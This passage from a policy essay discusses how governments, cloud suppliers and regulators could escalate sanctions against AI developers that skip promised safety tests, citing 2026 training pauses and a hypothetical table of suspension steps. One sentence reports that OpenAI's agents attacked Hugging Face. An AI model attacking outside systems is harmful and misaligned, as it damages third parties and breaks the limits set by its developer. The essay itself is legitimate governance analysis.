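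Australia could still have used retorsion, for example by postponing talks on new projects with OpenAI until the company handed over its records of the incident and promised to report any future breach to a named official within a few days. OpenAI could have met those conditions quickly. A heavier response would have been hard to justify, because OpenAI had found the breach itself and disclosed it, though late. Punishing the company for the breach alone might have discouraged other developers from searching their own records. The planned law may deal with this problem, since companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics.

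### When companies pause their own work

OpenAI and Anthropic each imposed pauses on some of their own work in 2026. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In late September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

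In each case the company decided when to stop, how much to stop and when to start again. OpenAI's condition was its own confidence, which no outsider could check or enforce. A company can also abandon a voluntary pause when a rival catches up. But the pauses show that large developers can interrupt training and restart it, so they could comply if a regulator ordered a temporary halt.

### A hypothetical case: the skipped test

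Suppose that an invented developer has agreed to give a public testing institute 30 days' access to each major model before releasing it. Its contracts with the government and with its cloud company contain the same promise, and a statute lets a regulator restrict untested models. The developer then releases a new model without giving the institute access. Other parties might respond as follows:

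| Step | Trigger | What stops | What is spared | What ends the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: the institute asks for an explanation | The model is on sale and the institute has no record of a test | Nothing | All sales and contracts | Proof of a test, or immediate access |
| Day 6: the government suspends new orders | No adequate answer within five days | New government orders for the new model | Older models and existing contracts | Access for the institute |
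| Day 15: the cloud company stops adding capacity | Still no access | Further growth of the new model | Service to existing users | Access for the institute |
| Day 30: the regulator suspends sales | Still no access | All use of the new model | Older models and customers' own data | A completed test and repair of any serious fault |

The developer would keep reporting incidents and fixing security flaws throughout, and its safety staff would stay in touch with the institute. If there were good evidence that the model was dangerous, the regulator would suspend sales at once, without waiting for day 30.

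A skipped AI test is easier to remedy than a forbidden nuclear test because the developer can still run the test it promised, which makes the condition for restoring cooperation simple. But if the developer has already published the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. Graduated suspension could then affect only the developer's later models, so testing before release is even more important for models that will be published this way.

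As it stands, the sequence would probably get the test done, but it would not deter a developer from skipping it at first. Suppose the new model brings in €20 million a day, including €1 million from new government orders. If the developer grants access at the end of day 14, it loses about €9 million in government orders but gains €600 million from starting sales 30 days earlier than the agreement allowed.

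The regulator could fix this by making the developer hand over what it earned before the institute completed the test. If the accusation proved wrong, the regulator could refund the money. A fine might also work. If the developer had an annual turnover of €20 billion, a fine at the EU's maximum rate of 3% would be €600 million, just enough to cancel the gain. The fine would not be enough if the regulator sometimes missed violations or imposed less than the maximum, or if the early release won customers who stayed.

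### Competition, dependence and political misuse

In the hypothetical case, one cloud company enforces its own contract. If several suppliers or rival developers agreed to cut a company off, competition authorities might see an illegal boycott. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the maker of a gas burner alleged that a trade association refused to approve the burner after tests influenced by the maker's competitors, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The US Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. In 1978, the court rejected an engineering society's argument that a ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected public safety.

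Companies can still set joint safety standards, but they should not decide together whom to punish. It would be safer if the public institute established that a developer had missed a test and each supplier then acted under its own contract. A statute requiring suppliers to act would be safer still. Nvidia and Google would need to be especially careful under the White House accord, because they supply chips or computing power to other signatories.

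A government that depends on the developer may also be unable to carry out its threat. If hospitals and the armed forces already use the new model, suspending it on day 30 could harm them more than the developer. The government can reduce this risk by keeping older, tested models available and by using more than one supplier. In February 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, but he gave the Defense Department and some others six months to comply. A delay that long gives a developer plenty of time to lobby against the suspension.

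The same case shows how a government could misuse these powers. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons; it had not skipped a safety test. The Defense Department also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and in March a federal judge in California blocked much of the government's action while the case continued. An official with the power to cut off developers that ignore safety can also use it against one that takes safety more seriously than the government would like. To make this harder, the agreement should define in advance what triggers a suspension, let an institute that ministers don't control decide whether that has happened, and limit the condition for restoring cooperation to the test itself. The developer should also be able to go to court quickly.

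The loss of safety information is harder to prevent, because outsiders depend on the developer for much of what they know. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI searched its own records and sent an email. A developer has little reason to search if it expects the same penalty whether or not it reports what it finds. A company that reports its own missed test within a day might therefore get two weeks to arrange a late test before it loses any government orders. A company that hides the missed test until a journalist discovers it could lose those orders at once.
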